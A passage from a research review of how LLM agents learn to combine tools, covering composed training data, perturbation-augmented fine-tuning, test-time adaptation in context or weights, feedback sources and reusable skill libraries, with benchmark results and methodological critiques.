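3. Another agent turns the walk into a realistic task, solves it with actual tool calls and writes checks on the final state of the services. The checks don't prescribe a sequence of calls, so an agent can pass by a different route.
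4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model than the one in training, attempts the tasks. Its successful trajectories become the SFT data.

The model being trained, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also has access to five irrelevant services and must look up what each tool does, so the training covers finding tools as well as combining them.

After SFT on 3,000 trajectories comes RL on 1,000 tasks. Each task has several criteria, and by this stage most attempts meet the easy ones. The reward therefore gives more weight to criteria that most attempts miss. The weight of a criterion is

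w = 0.01 + (1 − p)

where p is the share of the eight attempts at the task that met it. An attempt's reward is the total weight of the criteria it met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

Suppose all eight attempts at the consultancy's request move the meeting, six attach the right invoice and two give the new time in the email. The weights are then 0.01, 0.26 and 0.76. An attempt that gets everything right except the time earns 0.27 out of 1.03, or 26% of the full reward. With equal weights it would earn 67%, so correcting the email would add much less. If no attempt gives the right time, however, the extra weight doesn't help, because GRPO learns from differences between attempts and they all score the same on this criterion.

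### What composed training achieved

The table shows results on two benchmarks. AutomationBench is the set of 600 business workflows mentioned earlier. τ³-Banking tests customer support at a bank, where the agent has to look up information and follow the bank's policies.

| Training | AutomationBench (%) | τ³-Banking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 10.33 | 10.65 |
| SFT on 1,000 single-service trajectories | 12.83 | 9.62 |
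| SFT on 1,000 composed trajectories | 33.33 | 17.53 |
| SFT on 3,000 composed trajectories | 32.67 | 17.87 |
| The same 3,000, then RL | 32.33 | 16.49 |

The comparison between single-service and composed trajectories used the same SFT procedure and the same number of trajectories and environments. Training on single-service trajectories added 2.5 points on AutomationBench, while training on composed ones added 23. With 600 tasks, that difference is far too large to come from chance variation in the test.

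But a thousand composed trajectories probably contain much more practice than a thousand single-service ones, because each composed task involves at least seven visits to services, and the model has to carry information forward and reread stale values. Yang, Xu and colleagues mention greater task complexity and more diverse data among the likely reasons for the improvement. The model may have learned mostly to check its facts and not stop early. The τ³-Banking result fits this explanation, because composed training beat single-service training by almost 8 points there even though the benchmark concerns only one bank's support desk. A better control would use single-service tasks with just as many dependent calls.

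The main results also don't include a separate test on tool combinations kept out of training. AutomationBench can differ from the training tasks in its tools, instructions and subject matter, so its scores don't isolate the effect of new combinations. The researchers could fairly easily build a test that does from the service library, for example by keeping every task that uses calendar information in a mailbox out of training.

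Some indirect evidence suggests that the training carries over to new combinations. The library has about 100,000 possible pairs of services. A thousand tasks with five services each can cover at most 10,000 of them, or a tenth, and a much smaller share of the possible combinations of three or more. If the agent had to practise each combination separately, such a small sample should have had little effect on its performance on AutomationBench, an outside benchmark. The agent seems to have learned something general about combining services. But pairs it saw in training could still be common in AutomationBench, since business workflows tend to use the same popular kinds of application.

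Adding more combinations soon stopped helping. Each SFT trajectory came from a different set of services, so going from 1,000 to 3,000 trajectories tripled the number of sets, but the two scores in the table barely changed. The score on SkillsBench, which tests whether agents can use reusable skills, fell from 45.13% to 40.91%. Scores on all four benchmarks in this experiment had already improved with 100 trajectories. On this evidence, the first thousand composed tasks are a much better use of a limited budget than the next two thousand.

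The finished model scored 9.17 points higher than the original on average across eight benchmarks, but only 1.2 of those points came from RL. Most of RL's gain came from SkillsBench, where it raised the score from 40.91% to 47.71%. In the string experiments, by contrast, RL more than doubled success on new chains. RL may have added less here because the SFT trajectories came from a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That model scores 36.33% on AutomationBench, and after SFT the smaller model was already within four points of it.

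The final pass rate of 32.33% is higher than GPT-5.4's 27.67% and Claude Opus 4.6's 25.50%. But Qwen3.8-27B, a newer general-purpose model, scores 38.50% without this training. Outscoring the frontier models of early 2026 therefore does not prove that composed training is the best approach.

With partial credit, the trained model averages 72.68% across AutomationBench's six business areas, up from 41.94% before training. Since about a third of the runs were complete successes, the failed runs must have earned roughly 60% on average. In a business workflow, a partial success can be worse than no action. For example, if the consultancy's agent moves the meeting and finds the invoice but never sends the email, it has met most of the criteria, but Harlow turns up at the wrong time.

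### Variety in tools, names and feedback

Training data can also be too narrow in ways unrelated to how tools combine. In *GenTool*, He and colleagues (not the group behind the data-structure study) trained models on contrasting pairs of examples. In one kind of pair, a request appears first without a suitable tool and then with one. In the other, it appears first with a weak tool and then with a better one added. The model ranks the tools before it chooses.

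An eight-billion-parameter Llama model chose the right tool 90.15% of the time after this training. When trained on only one example from each pair, it reached 60.47%, although the smaller amount of data may explain part of the difference. Narrow training also reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy, from 45.33% without fine-tuning to 18.28% after fine-tuning on the original examples. He and colleagues also report a 67% drop in performance when they trained a model exclusively on cases similar to the test. Training data that closely resembles the expected requests may therefore be a poor choice, even for handling those requests.

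*Toolcompass* takes another approach to unfamiliar tools and groups them by function. This could help an agent treat a new expense database like the old one. Both papers are about new tools, so their results are a reason to vary the training data, but they aren't evidence about new chains of tools.

Lv and colleagues came closer to the problem of new combinations with Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), which replaces part of the SFT data, 30% by default, with disturbed versions of successful runs. In the first kind of disturbance, a tool returns unexpected feedback, such as an instruction to use another tool, and the model learns to change course. In the second, a necessary tool fails permanently, and the model learns to refuse. The third rewrites tool names and descriptions without changing what the tools do.

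The team then tested the models on the reversed dependencies from the OpenAgent experiment and on tasks that had become impossible. The figures are for 800 training steps. The losses come from the paper's summary table, which gives a smaller loss for ordinary SFT than the appendix does.

| SFT data | Points lost on reversed tasks | Correct refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 28.0 | 0.2 |
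| All three disturbances | 9.8 | 99.6 |
| Rewritten names and descriptions only | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| Unexpected feedback only | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Permanent failures only | 31.7 | 99.2 |

PAFT reduced the loss on reversed tasks by 18.2 points, and rewriting names and descriptions alone accounted for 17.4 of those points. The model did not learn to refuse unless the training data contained permanent failures. When 20% of the data was disturbed instead of 30%, the loss on reversed tasks was 15.8 points, and at 40% it was 11.1.

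None of the disturbances was designed to teach a reversed dependency. The varied names may have forced the model to read the descriptions, which then let it work out an order it had never practised. If so, habit was a bigger obstacle than weak planning.

But PAFT may have helped mainly with the new tools in the reversed tasks. In the medical setting, where the dependencies stayed the same, ordinary SFT lost 23 points, which is more than PAFT's whole improvement. A request like the consultancy's, in which only the combination is new, would be a better test.

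Training on disturbed data didn't stop the habit from forming either. The loss on reversed tasks was 2.8 points after 400 training steps and 10.7 after 600. Still, PAFT's most useful component for reversed tasks, rewriting tool names, takes little work to try, because developers can apply it to trajectories they already have without building new services.

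## How much can an agent learn after deployment?

Training before deployment has to leave out most combinations of tools, so an agent will eventually meet one it hasn't practised. Suppose the consultancy's agent sends Harlow the old meeting time, and someone at the firm corrects the mistake. An ordinary agent would start its next task with the same weights and no record of the correction, so it could make the same mistake again. An agent with adaptive learning would keep something from the first run.

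In experiments, agents that keep their experience can get much better at later tasks in the same environment, especially when they get automatic feedback on which attempts succeeded. It is harder to tell whether they get better at new combinations of tools, because later tasks often repeat earlier ones with different details.

### Two places to keep experience

The simplest way for an agent to keep experience is in its context, the text that the model reads before it acts. The harness might add the record of a past attempt, or a note such as "read the calendar again after moving a meeting". Researchers call this in-context learning, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

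An agent can also learn through changes to its weights. Retraining a whole model after every task would be slow and expensive, so researchers usually freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. They can train it with GRPO or with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own predictions. In one version of self-distillation, a copy of the model gets extra information, such as a successful attempt at the same task, and the model learns to match the copy's predictions without seeing that information.

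Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, describe most of the trade-offs in this table:

| | Context | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The agent can use the experience on its next task | The agent needs a round of training first |
| Cost | The model reads the experience again in every run | Updates are expensive, but using them adds little |
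| Capacity | Old and new experience compete for space in the prompt | Experience takes up no space in the prompt |
| Forgetting | Old experience may drop out when the space is full | An update that helps one task can harm others |
| Undoing a mistake | Someone can find the note and delete it | A reset removes everything the adapter has learned |

Agents can read far fewer tokens when their weights are adapted instead of their context. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in agents adapted to individual people. The agents with adapted weights read 62.6% fewer tokens on writing tasks and 88.3% fewer on charts.

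But stored experience can also reduce the number of tokens an agent uses. Jaglan and Barnes (2025), in *Continual Learning, Not Training*, tested their company's system on 98 questions about a simulated cyberattack. The system stores advice from a stronger model and gives it to a weaker one. The weaker model's token use fell from about 101,000 per question over the first 25 questions to 67,000 over the last 38, but its success rate didn't improve, staying between 52% and 57%.

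Forgetting is the main risk of changing the weights. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which fine-tuning on new tasks weakened a model's knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. It also reports that training on the model's own attempts, as RL does, tends to cause less forgetting than training on data from elsewhere. Training an adapter makes the damage reversible, because the original weights don't change.

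Developers can either keep an agent's past attempts in its context unchanged or build a memory system that summarises and selects from them. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on sequences of real-world tasks, measuring how much better each agent did than the same model without accumulated experience. Agents given the raw history did better than those with dedicated memory systems. With either approach, agents often relied too heavily on what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learned.

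*AMemGym* (2026) reports the opposite for long conversations, where a well-designed memory scored higher than raw history. The two results are compatible if raw history works well only until it gets too long for the model to find what it needs. However, *AMemGym* tests what an assistant remembers about a user, so it is weaker evidence about tool use. Summarized notes can also end up worse than no memory at all if a model keeps rewriting them, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026).

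### Comparing past attempts with weight updates

Mirtaheri and colleagues, who work at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, tested both places under the same conditions. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on 109 tasks in four environments:

- In SWE-bench Verified, the agent fixes bugs in a Python library called xarray (22 tasks).
- In AppWorld, it writes code that operates a user's apps, mainly the file system (21 tasks).
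- In ScienceWorld, it measures temperatures and melting points in a simulated laboratory (22 tasks).
- In BIRD-Critic-SQLite, it repairs faulty queries to a financial database (44 tasks).

The tasks in each environment arrive one at a time, in five different random orders. For each task, the procedure is:

1. The agent makes 16 separate attempts, using whatever it has learned from earlier tasks. The share that succeed is its score for the task.
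2. The benchmark reports how each attempt went, for example how many tests it passed.
3. The agent updates its context, its adapter or both.
4. It makes at least 16 more attempts at the same task and updates again. These attempts don't count towards the score.

The agent is scored on each task before it learns from it, so any improvement has to come from earlier tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues compared fourteen learning mechanisms. Four only keep past attempts in the context. They differ in whether they keep failures as well as successes, and in whether they drop the oldest attempts or stop adding new ones when the space is full. Eight combine one of these four with GRPO or with SDPO, a form of self-distillation. The last two use GRPO or SDPO alone.

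The table shows success rates in per cent. The rows with past attempts use the best of the four context policies, which keeps one success per task and stops when the space is full.

| | SWE-bench | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | BIRD | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO alone | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO alone | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
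| Past attempts alone | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Past attempts and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Past attempts and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Past attempts raised the mean by 20.6 points, and adding GRPO raised it by another 2.2. GRPO's effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 6.7 across the five task orders. It helped more consistently when the agent also kept its failures in the context, adding 6.3 points on average and improving the result in all four environments under all five orders.

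Of the four benchmarks, AppWorld is the closest to office work with several tools. Keeping past attempts raised the agent's success rate by 20.5 points, but only when it kept just the successful ones. When it also kept failed attempts, its success rate was 62.6% or 66.9%, depending on what it did when it ran out of space for them. Adding GRPO to the best context policy lowered the score by 3.7 points, although the uncertainty is about as large as the drop. With SDPO alone, the agent scored 13 points lower than with no learning.

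The adapter and the context can also become dependent on each other. Mirtaheri and colleagues removed the stored attempts from agents that had finished learning with both. On AppWorld, the model with only the adapter did worse than the original model, even on tasks used to train the adapter. A developer who clears such an agent's memory may therefore have to reset the adapter too.

A real deployment would give the agent much less to learn from. A single attempt at an xarray bug succeeds 13.4% of the time. If all the bugs were equally hard, 32 attempts would produce at least one success in 99% of cases:

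1 − (1 − 0.134)^32 ≈ 0.99

The true figure is lower because bugs vary in difficulty. Still, an agent that tried each bug once would have a success to remember from only about one task in seven, so its memory would fill much more slowly than in the experiment.

### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that, with past attempts in the context, the AppWorld agent soon stopped looking up its tools' documentation almost entirely, presumably because the earlier runs showed it how to use them. Its attempts got shorter, and it almost never ran out of turns. With GRPO or SDPO alone, it looked up documentation about as often as before. The coding and laboratory agents also spent less time exploring when they had past attempts in the context.

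The same agents also skipped checks they still needed. The database agent could test its repair with a query before submitting it. In one of the task orders, the original model did so in all 16 attempts at the last task, and the agent with past attempts did so in none. Every attempt failed, so the check made no difference here. In the runs that Mirtaheri and colleagues show, the repair failed because the grader required the rows in an order that the request hadn't specified, and an agent that learns from such a grader also learns from its wrong verdicts.

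In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally between the user and three roommates and request the money. In one run that used only past attempts, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted. In a run that also used GRPO, it worked out the right amount, $29.75, and read the three requests back before submitting. All 16 attempts with GRPO passed, compared with 10 of 16 without it.

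The agent read something back at the end in only 43.8% of attempts with GRPO, so checking can't fully explain its success. GRPO did bring back some kind of checking in all four environments, but not the unnecessary lookups. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that RL corrects shortcuts that the stored examples encourage but the current task doesn't reward. They acknowledge they haven't shown that the checks cause the higher scores.

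Skipping checks could be especially harmful with a new combination of tools. If the consultancy's agent has ten successful runs of "find the invoice, then email it" in its context, it has examples of how to use both tools, but none of reading the calendar again after moving a meeting. The stored runs could create the same kind of habit as SFT did in the OpenAgent experiment, where trained models kept to their old order after the dependencies changed.

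### Repeated tasks or new combinations?

All the tasks in a sequence share an environment, so the agent keeps using the same tools and data. Much of what it learns is how those tools and data work, which would help with both familiar and new combinations. The sequence could show that the agent has also learned to handle new combinations only if the later tasks required them.

The AppWorld tasks don't meet this condition. The 21 tasks come from seven templates with three variants each. Whatever the order, seven tasks are the first of their kind and the other 14 follow a variant that the agent has already attempted. Suppose past attempts don't help at all with the first seven, leaving them at 57.7%, and raise the other 14 to 88.4%. The average is then

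(7 × 57.7% + 14 × 88.4%) / 21 ≈ 78.2%

which is exactly the observed score. Repeated errands could therefore account for the whole improvement. The actual share is probably smaller, because the context has limited space and may not hold every earlier variant. Reporting the scores for the first variant of each template separately would help settle the question, and the experiment's logs should already contain them.

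Past attempts raised the agent's success on the xarray bugs by 20 points. Each bug is a separate issue, so this is better evidence that experience helps with tasks that aren't near-copies. But the agent fixes them all with shell commands, so they have little to do with feeding one tool's output into another.

Experience from a different environment can even make an agent perform worse. When Mirtaheri and colleagues gave agents stored attempts from another environment, success on the xarray bugs rose, but success on AppWorld fell below that of the original model. They tested only one finished agent for each environment and context policy, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

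### Breaking a crowded page into parts

Li and colleagues take a different approach with Test-Time Environment Decomposition (TTED), in which a web agent practises on simplified versions of the task in front of it. On a crowded CompWoB+ page, the agent works in small steps:

1. It chooses a sub-goal, such as filling in one form, and extracts the part of the page that this sub-goal needs.
2. It proposes an action for that part.
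3. It assesses the sub-goal, the extract and the action. On CompWoB+, a script also tries the action in an isolated copy, so a mistake does no harm. If a step fails, the agent tries again, up to a limit.
4. It writes a short summary of the successful step and moves on.

The agent then attempts the full page with its successful steps in the context as examples. This raised success at eight components from 19% to 61% for Qwen3-8B and from 46% to 88% for GPT-4o-mini, and cut the excess drop from 46 points to about four for both models.

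On CompWoB+, TTED seems to help more by simplifying the page than by teaching the agent to combine parts of a task. The examples come only from the current task, and the agent carries nothing over to the next one. A few successes on separate parts are also unlikely to have taught it to combine them, since practice on single operations helped little in the data-structure experiments. More likely, both models could already combine the parts but lost track of them on a crowded page. The extra tries probably helped too. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary agent the same number of script-checked attempts on the full page.

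A second version of TTED does change the weights. Li and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-8B on part of WebArena, a set of realistic websites, with the model's assessments of its own steps as the only feedback. Success rose from 12.1% to 21.0%, while the same kind of training on whole pages reached 12.5%. Even RL on whole pages with correct rewards reached only 14.8%. The agent still splits pages after training, so part of the gain may come from the simpler input. But its success also rose from 18.2% to 22.7% on WorkArena, a benchmark of workplace software it hadn't trained on.

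This suggests that the agent learned a general way to divide up a page, which could help with arrangements it has never seen. The method might help less when one part depends on another. Splitting the consultancy's request would help only if the agent kept track of what each part needs from the others. The agent would also need a safe copy of the calendar and mailbox to practise on.

### Where the feedback comes from

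In the Apple experiment, a program checked every attempt by the agents. Few offices have such a program. The alternatives are to have people or another model judge the runs.

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues recruited 30 people to work with agents built on Qwen3.6-35B. Each person completed 20 tasks, either writing abstracts for research papers or making charts. They could send the agent messages, edit its work, change its plan and correct the checklist it used to assess the result. Ten worked with an agent that stored what it learned in its context, ten with one that updated its weights, and ten with one that didn't learn.

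The scores are the percentage of checklist items that the agent met without help. Each original task was scored before the agent had received any feedback on it. The held-out tasks came after all 20 sessions.

| | Original tasks, no learning | Original tasks, with learning | Held-out tasks, no learning | Held-out tasks, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context, abstracts | 81.7 | 85.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
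| Context, charts | 77.0 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 92.1 |
| Weights, abstracts | 82.8 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Weights, charts | 69.0 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 |

Both approaches worked within 20 sessions. The table doesn't show which is better, because different people with different standards tested them.

Written comments were only a small part of the useful feedback. In a separate comparison on charts, an agent that learned from messages alone improved from 66.4% to 68.0%, while one that learned from everything people did reached 75.6%. If someone at the consultancy corrects the time in a draft email, the agent may learn more from that edit than from a remark that the email was wrong.

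These results concern writing and design, not combinations of tools. Human feedback may also miss the silent failures that matter most here, because people can't correct a mistake they don't notice. A user can see a badly chosen colour in a chart, but won't notice that an email gives the old meeting time unless they have just checked the calendar.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *One Rollout Is All You Get*, studied agents that get no reliable feedback at all. Their agents operate websites and phone apps through the screen. They have one attempt at each task, in the order the tasks arrive, and never find out whether they succeeded. After each run, the team's method, SOLO, works as follows:

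1. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, reads the request, the screens and the actions, and decides whether the run succeeded.
2. If the judge decides that it failed, the same model looks for a smaller task that the first part of the run did complete. A separate check has to confirm this.
3. The successful runs and confirmed parts go into a small store that holds the four most recent.
4. As long as the store contains at least one run that the judge counted as a success, each addition leads to a small update of the adapter.

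SOLO improved two open models by three to six points on all three benchmarks. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 20.1% to 24.9% on WebArena. Two methods that used the same judge and stored experience in the context scored within about two points of the original agents on the web tasks.

Only 66% of the runs the judge accepted on WebArena had succeeded, and only 51% on VisualWebArena, a similar benchmark with more images. GPT-5 was a more accurate judge on both, but the agents it helped to train did slightly worse.

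One reason SOLO tolerates these errors may be that it doesn't copy the accepted runs. At each point in a run, it makes the model's four most likely next tokens more likely and all others less likely, without changing the order of those four. This also limits what the agent can learn from a success. Suppose the consultancy's agent prefers to start with `find_invoice` but happens to try `list_events` first and succeeds. SOLO's update isn't designed to rank `list_events` above `find_invoice`, so that success would do little to change which tool the agent tries first.

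Without the parts saved from failed runs, SOLO kept only about a third of its improvement over the original agent. For the consultancy, a run that found Harlow's invoice but emailed the wrong time could become an example of how to find an invoice. That is useful practice, but it leaves out the step that went wrong, rereading the calendar.

Each task also appears three times, and many share a template. For two of the four pairings of model and web benchmark, nearly all the improvement came in the second and third rounds, when the agent repeated the same tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B's runs also grew two to three steps longer on the web tasks, and by the third round about one in six reached the step limit. Resetting the adapter restores the original agent, but it is hard to know when to reset it without reliable feedback, which is one reason to monitor an agent that learns on its own.

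SOLO's gain of three to six points is far smaller than the 20 points the Apple agents gained from past attempts with a verifier. Feedback explains only part of the difference, because the Apple agents also had 32 attempts at each task and were tested with different models and benchmarks. But SOLO's conditions are much closer to those of an ordinary office.

### Choosing when to update

SDPO's result on AppWorld shows that an agent that updates its weights after every task can end up worse than one that never learns. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) trained a model to decide for each request whether an update is worthwhile. The model can answer directly, load an adapter it trained earlier, save material for later, or train a new adapter with one of five methods. Each adapter is separate, so a bad one doesn't damage the others or the original model.

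In training, the model receives the reward

R = (U − U₀) − λ(C − C₀)

minus a small penalty for invalid actions. U is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and C is the cost of the computing. U₀ and C₀ are the values for answering directly, and λ sets how much computing matters. Suppose an update adds 0.3 to the weighted cost. If it turns a wrong answer into a right one, the reward is 0.7. If the direct answer was already right, the reward is −0.3, so the model learns to leave such questions alone.

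Lu and Kankanhalli trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose a method for each question, which raised its success on 176 test questions from 25.6% to 51.0%. Instructing the model to choose, without training it to, gave only 27.1%. Using the same method every time gave between 24.8% and 33.5%. One method, which trains on a document supplied with the question, raised success on questions about a passage by 43 points but lowered it in mathematics by 37.

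They chose the questions because an update was likely to help with them, so the gain would be smaller in an ordinary mix. The questions were also mostly about texts, mathematics, code and puzzles, and didn't require chains of tool calls. An agent may find it harder to recognise that a new combination of tools is a reason to learn. The consultancy's new request mentions a client, an invoice and a meeting, all of which the agent has handled many times, and nothing in the wording shows that the combination is new.

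## Does what an agent has learned carry over to new combinations?

Researchers who report that an agent "improves with experience" could mean any of three gains. Suppose the consultancy's agent has just completed the task "Send Harlow's latest invoice to accounts".

| Gain | Next request | What the agent can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a task | The same request, a month later | The whole run, including the client's name |
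| Solving a variant | "Send Birch's latest invoice to accounts" | The same dependency graph with another name |
| Joining known pieces | "Email the client I'm seeing next their latest invoice, and tell them when we meet" | The single calls, but not the links between them |

Only the last request needs a new combination. An average over many tasks can hide how the agent does on it. Say 60% of requests are repeats and gain 30 points, 30% are variants and gain 20, and 10% need a new combination and lose 10. The average still rises by 23 points:

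0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 23

### How a successful run becomes a skill

Agents can save a sequence of tool calls that worked and use it again as a single step. Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCraft*, call such a saved sequence a skill and store it as a small program. Their agents follow four steps:

1. The agent looks through its stored skills and tries one that seems to fit the task.
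2. If no skill fits, or the skill fails, the agent solves the task with ordinary tool calls.
3. It rewrites the successful calls as a program, with inputs in place of the particular names and values.
4. It runs the program, and software checks the result. The checks reject invalid code, report crashes, and turn down a skill if more than half of its output fields are empty, zero or "Unknown".

The program passes each result straight to the next call, so the model no longer has to copy values out of a long history. On tasks that GPT-5.2 solved both with and without skills, using them cut its token use from 1.23 million to 0.26 million per task. Its success rate on the 126 tasks rose from 87% to 90%. GLM-4.7 improved the most, from 72% to 86%, while Kimi-K2-Thinking stayed at 44%.

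These results mostly concern variants. Each task repeats the same work on three to five items, such as analysing the history of five code repositories, so an agent can write a skill for the first item and run it on the others.

Chen and colleagues also gave agents skills from earlier tasks. The 126 tasks form 21 families, each with three easy versions, two medium ones and one hard one. Since each family has only one hard task, an agent that uses skills from the hard task on that family's hard task is repeating the same task, while one that uses skills from the easy versions is attempting a variant.

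| Source of the skills | Claude Sonnet 4.5, hard tasks solved | Claude, tokens saved | Gemini 3 Pro, hard tasks solved | Gemini, tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 20 of 21 | 0% | 16 of 21 | 0% |
| The same hard tasks | 20 of 21 | 76% | 21 of 21 | 42% |
| Easy versions | 21 of 21 | 19% | 19 of 21 | 41% |

Claude saved four times as much on repeated tasks as on variants. The hard tasks need five calls per item and the easy ones three, so a skill learned on an easy task may cover only some of the calls a hard one needs. But Gemini saved about the same on both, and with 21 tasks, a difference of one or two successes is weak evidence.

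*SkillCraft* comes closest to testing combinations of known pieces in a mode that lets skills call other skills. In this mode, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90% to 79%. Claude's stayed at 96%, but its token use rose by more than half. In one failure, a skill that looked up dog breeds returned an empty field for a rare breed, which crashed the skill that called it and the one above that. Chen and colleagues conclude that small, well-tested skills are more reliable than deep hierarchies. They used the same 126 tasks for this comparison, so it measures the drawbacks of stacking skills but gives little evidence about how agents handle requests with an unfamiliar structure.

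### Which stored skill helps with the calendar request?

Suppose the consultancy's agent has saved two skills. `next_meeting` returns the client, time and address from the first calendar entry. `send_invoice` takes a client's name and an address and emails the latest invoice. The agent wrote `send_invoice` during a week of requests about Birch, and left "Birch" as the default client name.

The agent now gets the full request from the start of the report, with the €10,000 condition. `next_meeting` helps because it returns "Harlow", which `find_invoice` needs.

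When the agent uses the `send_invoice` skill, it emails the wrong invoice. The request doesn't name a client, so the agent might pass the skill only the address it has just read from the calendar. The program then fills in the missing name, and Harlow receives Birch's invoice. The checks in *SkillCraft* wouldn't catch this error, because the code is valid, every call succeeds and no output is empty.

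Deleting the default name would prevent that mistake but leave another. `send_invoice` finds the invoice and sends it in a single call, but for the new request the agent has to make a decision after finding the invoice and before sending it. By the time the agent learns that the invoice is for €14,000, it has already sent the email without the meeting time. Here the agent would do better to ignore its skill and go back to the separate tools.

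Even `next_meeting` is safe only at the start. Once Harlow's meeting has moved to Friday, someone else may be next in the calendar, and a second call would return that person's time and address, so the agent has to look for Harlow by name. A skill's usefulness depends on where in the new dependency graph the agent uses it, and an agent that judges skills by their names or past success can't take that into account.

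### Retrieving similar experience

An agent that keeps its past attempts can look up the most similar ones when a new request arrives. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turned ten existing datasets into streams of tasks and compared more than ten kinds of memory. After each task, the agent learns whether its answer was right and updates its memory.

Finding the most similar past tasks and putting them in the prompt, without summarising them, improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on the tool-use dataset. Its score for choosing the right function rose from 76% to 88%, and its accuracy rose from 62% to 72%. A more elaborate method that distils past runs into reusable workflows scored 76% and 62%, the same as using no memory.

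Showing the model its most recent tasks, similar or not, raised the two scores to 82% and 66%. So about half of the improvement in choosing functions came from having any recent examples, and the rest came from their similarity. The tool-use tasks take a single turn, so this tests repeats and variants. Similarity may be a poor way to choose examples for a new combination, because the past tasks closest in wording to the calendar request are probably ordinary invoice tasks.

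### Skills from a public library

An agent can use skills it didn't write. A skill is a text file of instructions, sometimes accompanied by code, and people have published tens of thousands of them since Anthropic introduced a format in October 2025. The agent sees each skill's name and description and decides whether to open the file.

SkillsBench makes this easy by giving the agent a few skills that people wrote for the specific task. In one task, the agent has to find the days on which certain rivers flooded. One of its three skills explains how to download the water levels, another gives the web address of the flood thresholds, and the third contains code for counting flood days. Together they come close to a full solution.

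Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used more realistic conditions in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times each.

| Success rate (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must load the skills written for the task | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Receives those skills and decides which to load | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
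| Searches the library, which includes them | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Searches the library without them | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Skills written for the task raised Claude's score by 20 points, while general skills that it had to find for itself raised it by three. Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower with general skills than with none. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant instructions misled the two models. That may be true, but with 84 tasks, chance could produce differences of one to three points, so it is safer to conclude that general skills helped little.

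Some of the losses occurred because Claude didn't load the skills it needed. When it had the right skills available and could choose which to load, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when irrelevant skills were also available. When it had to search for skills, even the best search method returned an average of only 65.5% of the right ones in its first five results. The remaining losses came from difficulty fitting a general skill to a particular task.

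In a test by Vercel, a web hosting company, agents also often failed to open skills. According to The Decoder's *Agent skills look great in benchmarks but fall apart under realistic conditions*, they did not retrieve the available skill in 56% of cases. Putting the information directly into the prompt gave a perfect score, compared with at most 79% with skills. A small office with a dozen skills could also put their contents directly into the prompt.

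*WildClawBench* (2026) is a counterexample. Adding the three most downloaded public skills for each type of work, such as one that plans reminders from a calendar, improved results in all six categories. The researchers chose the skills, which spared the agent most of the search.

None of this measures learning from the agent's own experience, because other people wrote the skills. One part of the study does show an agent combining parts of existing skills. Liu and colleagues let the agent read the skills it had found, attempt the task, and then write new skills for it. In a programming task that split a model's computations across processors, Claude found two relevant skills but opened only one, and its program failed. The second time, it combined one skill's method for splitting the work with a coding pattern from the other, and the program passed every test.

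Rewriting skills in this way raised Claude's success from 40.1% to 48.2% when the library held the skills written for the task. Without those skills, success fell slightly, from 38.4% to 37.9%. Liu and colleagues describe the method as a multiplier of what the skills already contain. Some of the gain probably comes from the extra attempt, so a fairer baseline would give an agent without skills an extra attempt too.

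### Splitting a request and finding the pieces

To combine skills that have never been combined before, an agent has to work out which ones a request needs. *Compositional Skill Routing for LLM Agents* (Gao, 2026) tests this with 300 requests that each need several skills from a set of 2,209. Each skill is a description of a real MCP service. A model splits the request into sub-tasks, a search finds a skill for each sub-task, and a planner arranges the skills by their dependencies.

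The model often splits the request incorrectly. With ordinary splitting, the plan covered only 34.2% of the kinds of skill the steps needed. To fix this, Gao shows the model the skills the search found and lets it split the request again. One round raised the share of correct splits from 51.0% to 67.7%. The consultancy's agent might first split its request into "email the invoice" and "give the meeting time", then see that `find_invoice` requires a client's name and add a step to find that name.

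Gao calls splitting requests the primary bottleneck, but retrieval looks almost as serious. Even when a request was split correctly, the top-ranked skill was of the right kind only 41% of the time. These figures cover only planning, so errors in passing values between tools during a run would add to these failures.

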